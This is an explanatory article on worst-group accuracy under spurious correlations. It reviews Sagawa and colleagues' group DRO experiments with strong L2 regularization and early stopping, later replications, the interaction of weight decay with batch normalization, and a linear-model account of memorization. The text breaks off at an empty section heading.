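# Strong L2 regularization and worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

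## What is worst-group accuracy, and why do accurate networks score badly on it?

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group of test cases where it performs worst. Researchers report it when the training data contain a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that helps to predict the right answer in most of the data but fails in a minority of cases. A neural network trained on such data can score well on average and still get a large share of that minority wrong. In experiments in 2019 and 2020, researchers linked this failure to how closely the network fits its training data. They also found that a heavy penalty on the size of the network's weights could reduce the failure considerably when combined with the right training objective.

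The Waterbirds dataset illustrates the problem. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 184 show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

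A classifier that uses only the background labels 4,555 of those images correctly, or 95%, but mislabels every waterbird on land.

Real networks are less extreme. The slides Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used to present their work list a standard model's error on each kind of image: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The model must have learned something about birds, or it would have misclassified all the waterbirds on land. But its average error is only 3%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2%, so a 40% error rate on them adds less than half a percentage point. Average accuracy could be as high as 98.8% even if a classifier got every one of them wrong.

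### Groups, features and two more datasets

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, here the background. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are the small ones in which the correlation does not hold. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy on any group. It is 60% for the network in the slides and zero for the classifier that uses only the background.

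A core feature determines or tracks the label in every group, as the bird's shape and plumage do. A spurious feature predicts the label in most of the training data but not in the minority groups. A proxy rule is a decision rule that relies on the spurious feature instead of the core feature. For example, labeling a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it is a proxy rule that works well on the majority groups.

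Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough test examples from the rare groups, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the Waterbirds test set equally between land and water backgrounds. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, the classifier that uses only the background would average 50% instead of 95%.

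Studies of this problem often use two other datasets. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair color (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. Its training set has 162,770 images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The correlation is lopsided because 98% of the men are not blond, but 76% of the women are not blond either.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Because of an artifact of crowdsourcing, 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions. Such pairs make up only 7% of the data, so a classifier cannot reach high accuracy using negation words alone, as it can using the background in Waterbirds.

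LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of every group:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
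| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

LaBonte and colleagues caution that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which researchers conventionally leave uncorrected. They also note that the group with the lowest test accuracy is usually, but not necessarily, a minority group.

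Researchers still use benchmarks of this kind, including Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), who tested their method on several of them in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Networks newer than those of 2019 also have the problem. In controlled comparisons of models that match images with text, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that larger versions gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, while their worst-group accuracy on another benchmark fell by 4.2%. The problem occurs outside benchmarks too. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, cite networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest x-rays that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

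### Perfect fit and memorization

A network is overparameterized when it has enough adjustable weights to fit every training example. Interpolation means fitting them all, with zero or nearly zero training error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of image datasets with random ones and found that standard networks, trained with the usual settings, fit the random labels perfectly. Random labels contain no general pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorized them, which means they fit each training example through details peculiar to it that don't help on new examples.

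Classical statistics treats a perfect fit to the training data as a sign that a model will do badly on new data. Large networks often fit perfectly and still do well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) think this still lacks a full explanation. The classical guarantees depend on limits to the range of models that training could return, and for networks of modern size they are too weak to be useful.

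That debate concerns average error, though, and a network can have low average error while memorizing many of the examples in small groups. A network can classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly because it has learned what a waterbird looks like, or because it has memorized those 56 images and uses the background for everything else. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that overparameterized networks memorized the minority examples, fitting them through patterns that did not carry over to new ones. Bayat and colleagues compare this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the center and added epicycles for the planets that did not fit.

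### Three training objectives

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss. The loss on an example is a non-negative number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the label. L(g) is the mean loss over the training examples in group g, and p(g) is that group's share of the training set.

Average-loss training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization or ERM, is the default. It minimizes the mean loss over all examples, which is the same as

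Σ p(g) · L(g), summed over all groups.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor, usually 1/p(g). The shares then cancel, every group counts equally, and the quantity to minimize becomes

Σ L(g).

In Waterbirds this makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest:

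max L(g), taken over all groups.

Group DRO takes its name from distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that prepare a model for the worst of a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the known groups. The worst mixture can always consist of a single group, so the problem reduces to the maximum above. In these forms, both reweighting and group DRO require a group label for each training example, but not for test examples.

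Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on each of the two majority groups of Waterbirds and 2 on each of the two minority groups, while another has a loss of 0.15 on all four. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.11 compared with 0.15. The second has the lower loss under reweighting, which adds the four group losses with equal weight (0.6 compared with 4.02), and under group DRO, which uses only the largest group loss (0.15 compared with 2).

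Reweighting and group DRO agree here, but they can give different solutions when some groups are harder to fit than others, since the sum can be low even when one group's loss is high. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), and under some technical conditions, some choice of weights always reproduces the group DRO solution. Finding those weights is no easier than solving the group DRO problem. Neural network losses are not convex, and the same paper gives a toy nonconvex example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while reweighting gives 1.0 for every choice of weights.

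### How group DRO works, step by step

The obvious procedure is to find the group with the highest loss, train on that group alone for a moment, and repeat. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces the method this way before giving the real algorithm, which is gentler. It keeps a weight q(g) for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, all groups being equally likely, and draw a training example from it.
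2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply q(g) by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Renormalize, dividing all the group weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change θ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, with the length of the step proportional to q(g).

The second step is exponentiated gradient ascent, called "ascent" because it changes the group weights to raise the weighted loss Σ q(g) · L(g), while the updates to θ lower it. With four groups at 0.25 each and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies the chosen group's weight by about 1.22. After renormalizing, that group's weight is about 0.29 and the other three are about 0.24 each. A loss of zero multiplies the weight by 1, which leaves all four weights unchanged.

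Sagawa and colleagues had found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. They proved that the gradual version converges when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. There is no such proof for neural networks, but the algorithm has behaved well in practice. It adds less than 5% to the running time.

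Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model performs poorly on that group. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, show that this assumption can fail in speech recognition, where the usual loss tends to grow with the length of the recording. In their data Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the system recognized best. If a group's loss stays highest for reasons that training cannot remove, that group can end up with nearly all the weight.

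### Penalties, weight decay and early stopping

All three objectives concern the fit to the training data. Regularization restrains that fit.

An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the training objective, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ is a coefficient the experimenter chooses. Training then gives up some fit in exchange for smaller weights, by an amount that depends on λ. The usual value for ResNet-50, a common image network, is 0.0001, and at that setting the network can still fit its training data perfectly.

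Weight decay has a similar effect to an L2 penalty, but it works by shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step, in addition to the ordinary update. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, once λ is rescaled by the step size. They are not equivalent under Adam and similar optimizers, which divide each weight's gradient by its typical past size and so weaken the penalty's effect on weights with large gradients. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the equivalence fails even for gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Many papers and software libraries nevertheless use the two names interchangeably.

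Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training data perfectly, without changing the objective. The weights have fewer steps to move away from their starting values.

### The puzzle of zero training loss

Group DRO seems a natural way to improve poor worst-group accuracy because it trains on whichever group does worst, such as waterbirds on land. However, an overparameterized network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. L(g) is then almost zero for every group, and because loss can't be negative, the average, sum and maximum of the group losses are all close to their minimum. At that point, the group weights and θ stop changing.

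This is close to what happens in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on average loss with ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training data in all three datasets but far lower on the test data. The network classified nearly all the training waterbirds on land correctly but made errors on new ones. Group DRO acts only on the training loss, and a model with zero training loss is already optimal for both average-loss training and group DRO.

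## What did strong regularization change in the original experiments?

Group DRO has nothing left to optimize once every group's training loss is near zero. To keep the losses from getting that low, Sagawa and colleagues used either a much larger L2 penalty or early stopping. On both image datasets, either change raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to about 85% or higher. Under average-loss training, the same changes lowered worst-group accuracy.

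### The training runs

For each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues took a pretrained network and trained it further on that dataset. They used a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ordinary photographs for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model from 2018, for MultiNLI. The default runs used standard settings and lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, which was long enough for the networks to fit their training data almost perfectly.

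The strong-penalty runs used an L2 penalty of λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, up from 0.0001. The smaller increase was enough to control overfitting on CelebA. The early-stopping runs kept the default settings and ended after one epoch, or three for BERT.

Worst-group test accuracy came out as follows, in percent:

| Setting | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
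| Default | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy changed much less than worst-group accuracy. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's average fell from 97.4% to 96.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.7% to 93.5% on CelebA. Early stopping lowered it somewhat more on these image datasets, to 93.2% and 91.8% respectively.

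### How the penalty and the objective work together

A group's generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on that group's training examples and on new examples from the same group. In the default runs, the worst group had a very large gap. On CelebA, the model trained to minimize average loss had a worst-group accuracy of 99.9% in training and 41.1% in testing.

The strong penalty shrank that gap. On CelebA the two figures became 40.4% and 37.8% for average-loss training, and 93.4% and 86.7% for group DRO. On Waterbirds the difference between them fell from 40 points to 14 for average-loss training and from 23 to 13 for group DRO. (These differences are approximate, since the worst group in training need not be the worst in testing.)

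With a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, a group that does well in training also tends to do well in testing. But the penalized network no longer fits every training example, and the training objective determines which ones it fits poorly. Average-loss training fits small groups poorly because they hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, a network trained this way correctly classified 97.6% of all training images but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss instead, and at the same penalty its network correctly classified at least 97.5% of the training images in every group.

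With early stopping, group DRO again had much higher worst-group accuracy than average-loss training. After one epoch on Waterbirds, average-loss training had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training set and 6.7% on the test set, compared with 74.2% and 86.0% for group DRO. Group DRO's test figure is higher than its training figure probably because the training figure includes mistakes from the start of the epoch, when the network had learned very little about the task.

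### Average-loss training got worse

Under average-loss training, strong regularization increased reliance on spurious features on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. On CelebA it fell from 41.1% to 37.8% with the strong penalty and to 25.0% with early stopping. On MultiNLI it changed by only 0.3 points.

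On Waterbirds, a network trained for one epoch correctly classified 6.7% of the test images in its worst group, and one trained for 300 epochs correctly classified 60.0%. If the second network had only memorized the exceptions in the training set, it would not have done better on new ones. It must also have learned something real about birds while fitting those exceptions, and regularization that prevented the fit also prevented that learning.

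When training minimized average loss on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy. Anyone choosing λ by average accuracy would therefore have chosen the strong penalty.

### Does group DRO work only with a strong penalty?

On CelebA, group DRO with default settings did no better than average-loss training. People sometimes summarize the paper by saying that group DRO works only with strong L2 regularization, but that fits only CelebA, not the other two datasets.

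On Waterbirds, group DRO with the default penalty improved worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points over average-loss training, and the strong penalty added another 7.7. More than two thirds of the total improvement therefore came without the strong penalty. The paper describes the default group DRO models as performing similarly to the average-loss ones, which is hard to reconcile with 76.9% against 60.0%. Group DRO's weights affect training before the losses get close to zero, so the two methods can produce networks that both fit the training set perfectly but have learned different things.

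The reliability of the 16.9-point gain is uncertain because the paper gives a single figure for each default run. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with three runs per method in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Without early stopping, group DRO averaged 68.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as the 68.9% for average-loss training, and 66.3% on CelebA, compared with 44.0%, so this time the gain was on CelebA rather than Waterbirds. They had tuned the penalty and learning rate for group DRO, so these aren't default settings, but the standard deviations of 6.0 and 7.8 points between runs suggest caution about any single figure. With early stopping, group DRO averaged 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.6 points.

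On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalty strengths (λ) from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than that of BERT without a penalty. Early stopping, however, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Izmailov and colleagues varied weight decay for BERT under average-loss training. As they raised the decay coefficient from 0 to 1, 3 and 10, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.2%, 43.0% and 23.4%. Average accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 63.5%. The larger values therefore damaged the model as a whole rather than just shifting errors from one group to another, so an L2 penalty is not interchangeable with early stopping.

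### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, generalization gaps differed between groups. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point for the largest. Since the smallest group also had the lowest test accuracy, 84.6%, its training accuracy must have been 100%. The network therefore still fit all 56 waterbirds on land, although the penalty kept it from fitting all its training data.

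Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups. The objective becomes

max [ L(g) + C/√n_g ], taken over all groups,

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the experimenter chooses. The term is a rough estimate of how much higher the loss will be on new examples. Its form comes from classical results in statistics, in which the bound on the generalization gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

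On Waterbirds the best value of C was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds on land. If the loss on landbirds on land is 0.30, training will keep concentrating on waterbirds on land until their loss is down to about 0.07. In average-loss training, the same term would only add a constant to the total and leave the best θ unchanged.

With this adjustment and the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps already differed less from group to group, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. If C is too high, the small groups do better but the large ones do worse, as happened on Waterbirds at C = 4.

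### Comparison with reweighting

Reweighting is simpler than group DRO, so it matters whether it works as well. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by drawing training examples from every group equally often. For each of the three objectives, they tried several penalty strengths and kept the model and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labeled data held out from training). Because of this search, the figures differ from those above.

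| Dataset | Test accuracy (%) | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| | worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| | worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| | worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The ICLR 2020 abstract of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports an improvement of 10 to 40 percentage points from regularized group DRO. This table supports that range, with gains over average-loss training of 11 points on MultiNLI, 28 on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. If both objectives were compared at the same strong penalty, the gain on Waterbirds would be 63 points, but much of that is because the penalty harms average-loss training.

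On images, reweighting achieved most of the improvement. Group DRO beat it by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but only group DRO used the adjustment for group size. Sagawa and colleagues tried the adjustment at only one penalty strength per dataset to limit this advantage. Still, the adjustment had added 5.9 points on Waterbirds in the earlier comparison, so group DRO's lead there may come more from the adjustment than from minimizing the worst group's loss. The case for group DRO is stronger on MultiNLI, where reweighting did slightly worse than average-loss training. Sagawa and colleagues think reweighting overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

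All these results depend on a validation set with group labels. The one for Waterbirds has an unusually high share of exceptions, because its backgrounds are split evenly, as in the test set. Izmailov and colleagues list 133 waterbirds on land in it, more than twice the 56 in the training set. In most applications the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then be harder and noisier.

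### Imperfectly specified groups

Group DRO also needs someone to identify the spurious attribute in advance. To test the method when that knowledge is imprecise, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label. They used a related attribute, lipstick, and four irrelevant ones: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colors make 64 groups.

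With the strong penalty, group DRO on these 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. The imprecise groups thus kept about five sixths of the gain. But this is a fairly easy test, because the experimenters chose lipstick knowing that gender was the attribute they needed to approximate. It doesn't show how group DRO would perform if nobody had suspected gender.

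### How strong was the strong penalty?

Sagawa and colleagues increased λ 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1.0. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For each value of λ, they used the highest rate at which training remained stable.

This matters because the two settings act together. With r for the learning rate, a step of gradient descent with an L2 penalty is

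θ ← (1 − rλ)θ − r × (gradient of the loss).

(Some authors put a factor of 2 in front of λ, which cancels when comparing runs.) Each step therefore shrinks the weights by the fraction rλ. The paper does not report this product, but its settings are enough to compute it:

| Dataset | Setting | Learning rate r | λ | r × λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | default | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| | strong | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
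| CelebA | default | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| | strong | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ |

By this measure the penalty became 100 times stronger on both datasets, not 10,000 times on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA.

On Waterbirds, each step used 128 of the 4,795 training images, so 300 epochs take about 11,400 steps. The runs also used momentum of 0.9, which makes the total effect of each gradient about ten times larger. By a rough calculation, the strong penalty acting alone would therefore multiply the weights by about e^(−11,400 × 10 × 10⁻⁵) = e^(−1.14), or 0.32, over the whole run. The default penalty would shrink them by only about 1%. On CelebA, the strong penalty would roughly halve the weights, and the default would shrink them by less than 1%.

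In these runs, the default penalty was close to no penalty, and the strong one was less extreme than its λ suggests. The original recipe for training a ResNet from scratch starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, and their product, 10⁻⁵, is the same as in the strong Waterbirds run.

### What a penalty does to a network with batch normalization

ResNet-50's use of batch normalization is another reason λ doesn't directly measure how tightly the penalty constrains the network. For each unit in a normalized layer, the network computes the mean and standard deviation of the unit's input over a batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If all the weights feeding the unit double, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalized input stays the same.

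van Laarhoven (2017) worked out what this implies in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Shrinking all the weights of a normalized layer by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the function that the network computes. Every function available at one value of λ is still available at any other, at a cost as close to zero as one likes. For these layers the penalty can't favor simple functions over complicated ones.

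It does, however, change how fast the network learns. Only the direction of the weight vector w matters in a normalized layer, so what counts is how far each step turns it. If w becomes half as long, the gradient doubles. The step is then twice as long and acts on a vector half the length, so it turns the vector four times as far. The effective learning rate is therefore

r / ‖w‖².

By shrinking the weights, a penalty raises this rate. The gradient of the loss pushes the other way, since it is always at right angles to w in such a layer and each step makes w slightly longer. In a simple model of the process, van Laarhoven finds that the two effects balance when ‖w‖ is proportional to the fourth root of r/λ. Dividing r by the square of that length gives an effective rate proportional to √(rλ). (The paper prints √(r/λ) at this point, which appears to be a slip, as its own conclusion that the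 best r is proportional to 1/λ requires the product.)

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, test error was roughly constant across combinations of r and λ that gave the same effective rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after each step, λ had almost no effect on test error, except at very large values, which increased it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the idea more directly in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Their image networks had batch normalization in every layer except the last, so weight decay could constrain the function only in the last layer. They applied decay to the last layer alone, to the other layers alone, to both and to neither. Nearly all the benefit came from applying it to the normalized layers, where decay should not constrain the function.

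They then trained a network without weight decay but, after every epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to the norm they had in a network trained with weight decay. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the predictions, yet it recovered almost all of the benefit of weight decay. Adding weight decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) lists several results of this kind, including Li and Arora's finding that weight decay on scale-invariant layers can be replaced by a learning rate that grows exponentially. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) give an exact rule for how the effective step size changes under plain gradient descent. With constant settings, each step multiplies it by 1/(1 − rλ)² and divides it by a number that grows with the gradient. In a simplified model that they solve completely,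 the balance between these two effects is unstable, so the effective step size keeps oscillating.

### Did the penalty limit capacity?

Sagawa and colleagues explain the strong L2 penalty in classical terms, as a way to limit a model's capacity to fit its training data, but this explanation can't be right as it stands for most of a ResNet-50.

The original results also count against the idea that the penalty removed the network's capacity to fit the minority groups. On Waterbirds, ERM and group DRO used the same network, λ and learning rate, yet worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO. A better description is that the penalty made it harder to fit all the examples closely, and the objective determined which ones the network fit best.

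Shrinking the last layer's weights does change the network's outputs, because no batch normalization follows that layer. Smaller weights there make the network less confident, which keeps the loss above zero. If they all shrink by the same factor, the same label still scores highest, so the penalty doesn't stop the network from classifying every training image correctly. But it does prevent the vanishing loss that makes group DRO ineffective. For this layer, λ matters more than rλ, because λ determines where training would eventually settle and the learning rate affects only how fast it gets there.

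Izmailov and colleagues found evidence that group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds came almost entirely from how the last layer used the features, rather than from better features. They took trained networks and retrained only the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group, which measures how much information about the core feature the earlier layers contain. Before retraining, early-stopped group DRO was 22 points ahead of average-loss training in worst-group accuracy. Afterward, average-loss training reached 91.1% and group DRO reached 89.9%.

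They found much the same for weight decay under average-loss training. On CelebA, the best setting beat no decay by about 5 points of worst-group accuracy, but after they retrained the last layer, the network without decay did better. Their largest coefficient was only 0.01, so the result doesn't directly cover λ = 1.0. The gain also differs from the decline that Sagawa and colleagues saw under average-loss training with their strong penalty on CelebA. The product rλ alone can't explain the difference. With a starting learning rate of 0.003, it reached 3 × 10⁻⁵, well above the 10⁻⁶ of the strong CelebA run.

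These results don't quite agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that weight decay on the last layer hardly mattered. But they measured average accuracy, and the weight the last layer gives to a spurious feature can greatly change worst-group accuracy while barely affecting the average.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) go further in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, concluding that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer, with or without batch normalization. Networks they trained with the same λ but different learning rates reached the same weight norm and training loss but had different test errors. In their account, decay helps by keeping the loss from vanishing, which keeps training steps noisy, and the noise moves the network toward solutions that generalize better. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value of rλ.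 But they too studied average error, and they used ordinary amounts of decay that still allowed a perfect fit. The strong-penalty networks on Waterbirds and CelebA did not fit their training data perfectly, so this conclusion may not apply to them.

### The missing control

The lower learning rate is another possible explanation. On Waterbirds, it was 100 times lower in the strong-penalty run than in the default run. Shrinking the weights to about a third of their length would raise the effective rate in the normalized layers roughly tenfold by the end of training, but it would still be well below the default. If total learning is the learning rate times the number of epochs, the 300 strong-penalty epochs were equivalent to between 3 and 30 default epochs. By the same calculation, the 50 epochs on CelebA were equivalent to between 5 and 18.

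The strong-penalty runs may therefore have worked partly as a form of early stopping. A run with the low learning rate and the default λ would have shown how much of the effect came from slower learning, but Sagawa and colleagues report no such run. Their search over penalty strengths doesn't show this either, because each λ was paired with its own learning rate. Izmailov and colleagues reused pairs from that search. For the middle penalty, these were a learning rate of r = 10⁻⁴ with λ = 0.1 on Waterbirds and λ = 0.01 on CelebA. On each dataset, the product rλ is the same as for the strong penalty.

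Slower learning could explain part of the drop under average-loss training, where the minority examples have little weight and the network learns them late. It can't be the whole explanation, since group DRO fit every group well at the same low learning rate.

Later researchers have mostly handled the problem by tuning the two settings together, as in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). The search in *Just Train Twice* (2021) again selected r = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 1 for group DRO on Waterbirds. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts group-robust training to tasks with structured outputs, still treats weight decay as part of what makes the method robust and recommends coefficients between 0.05 and 0.15.

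Stronger weight decay can help or hurt depending on the learning rate, even within a single study. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising the weight decay of group DRO from 0 to 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 10⁻³.

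## Why would a network that fits all its training data rely on the proxy?

A network can fit all its training data either by using the core feature or by following the proxy and memorizing the exceptions. Both give a training loss close to zero, so something else must determine which one the network learns. In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues proposed that a bias toward small weights does. When the core feature is noisy and exceptions are rare, following the proxy and memorizing the exceptions takes less total weight than using the core feature.

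### One core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features

Sagawa and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, where memorization is easy to define exactly. The label y and the spurious attribute a both take the values +1 and −1, with a = y in the majority groups and a = −y in the minority groups. Every example has:

- a core feature, which is y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_core
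- a spurious feature, which is a plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_spu
- N noise features, which carry no information about y or a and whose squares add up to about σ²_noise

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the sign of the score. An example's margin is its score times its label, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right.

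If N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. Putting weight along one example's noise vector then changes that example's score but has almost no effect on the score of any other training or test example. N therefore sets how much the model can memorize, and with N = 0 it can't memorize anything.

### Why training reaches the least-norm solution

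The training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Once the classifier gets every training example right, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction converges.

As the margins grow, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins. An example with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a margin of 20. For weights of a given length, the best direction is therefore the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, which is the max-margin solution. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in 2004 that training with an L2 penalty approaches this direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the same direction without a penalty if it runs for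 long enough. Both results hold however the groups are weighted in the loss.

The max-margin solution is also the least-norm solution. Suppose a weight vector of length 1 has a smallest margin of 0.1. Multiplying it by 10 raises every margin to at least 1 and gives a vector of length 10. If the smallest margin had been 0.2, multiplying by 5 would have been enough. So the direction with the largest smallest margin is the direction of the shortest vector that solves

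minimize ‖w‖², subject to margin ≥ 1 on every training example.

Nobody has to add a penalty for this preference to appear.

### What memorization costs

In the least-norm solution, the weights on the noise features are a sum of the training examples' own noise vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ. Sagawa and colleagues define a model as memorizing example i if

|αᵢ| ≥ γ²/σ²_noise,

where γ is a constant. Since αᵢ changes the score of example i by αᵢσ²_noise, this means that the example's own noise vector moves its score by at least γ². It also adds αᵢ²σ²_noise to the squared norm. Moving one example's score by 1 therefore costs 1/σ²_noise, and because the noise vectors are almost at right angles, the costs of different examples simply add up. The squared norm is, roughly, a count of memorized examples.

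Two propositions compare the extreme strategies. Proposition 1 concerns classifiers that ignore the core feature. A fixed weight on the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of at least 1 but pushes every minority example the wrong way, so the classifier has to memorize the minority. With n_min minority examples, some classifier of this kind has

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²_noise.

Proposition 2 concerns classifiers that ignore the spurious feature. The core feature works equally well in every group, but its noise puts some examples in every group on the wrong side. When σ_core = 1, that happens to 15.9% of them. The classifier must memorize at least a constant fraction of all n training examples, so every classifier of this kind has

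‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n/σ²_noise.

Here γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants. The weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of minority examples if the network relies on the proxy, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. If minority examples are a small enough share of the training set, relying on the proxy requires a smaller norm.

### The theorem and its conditions

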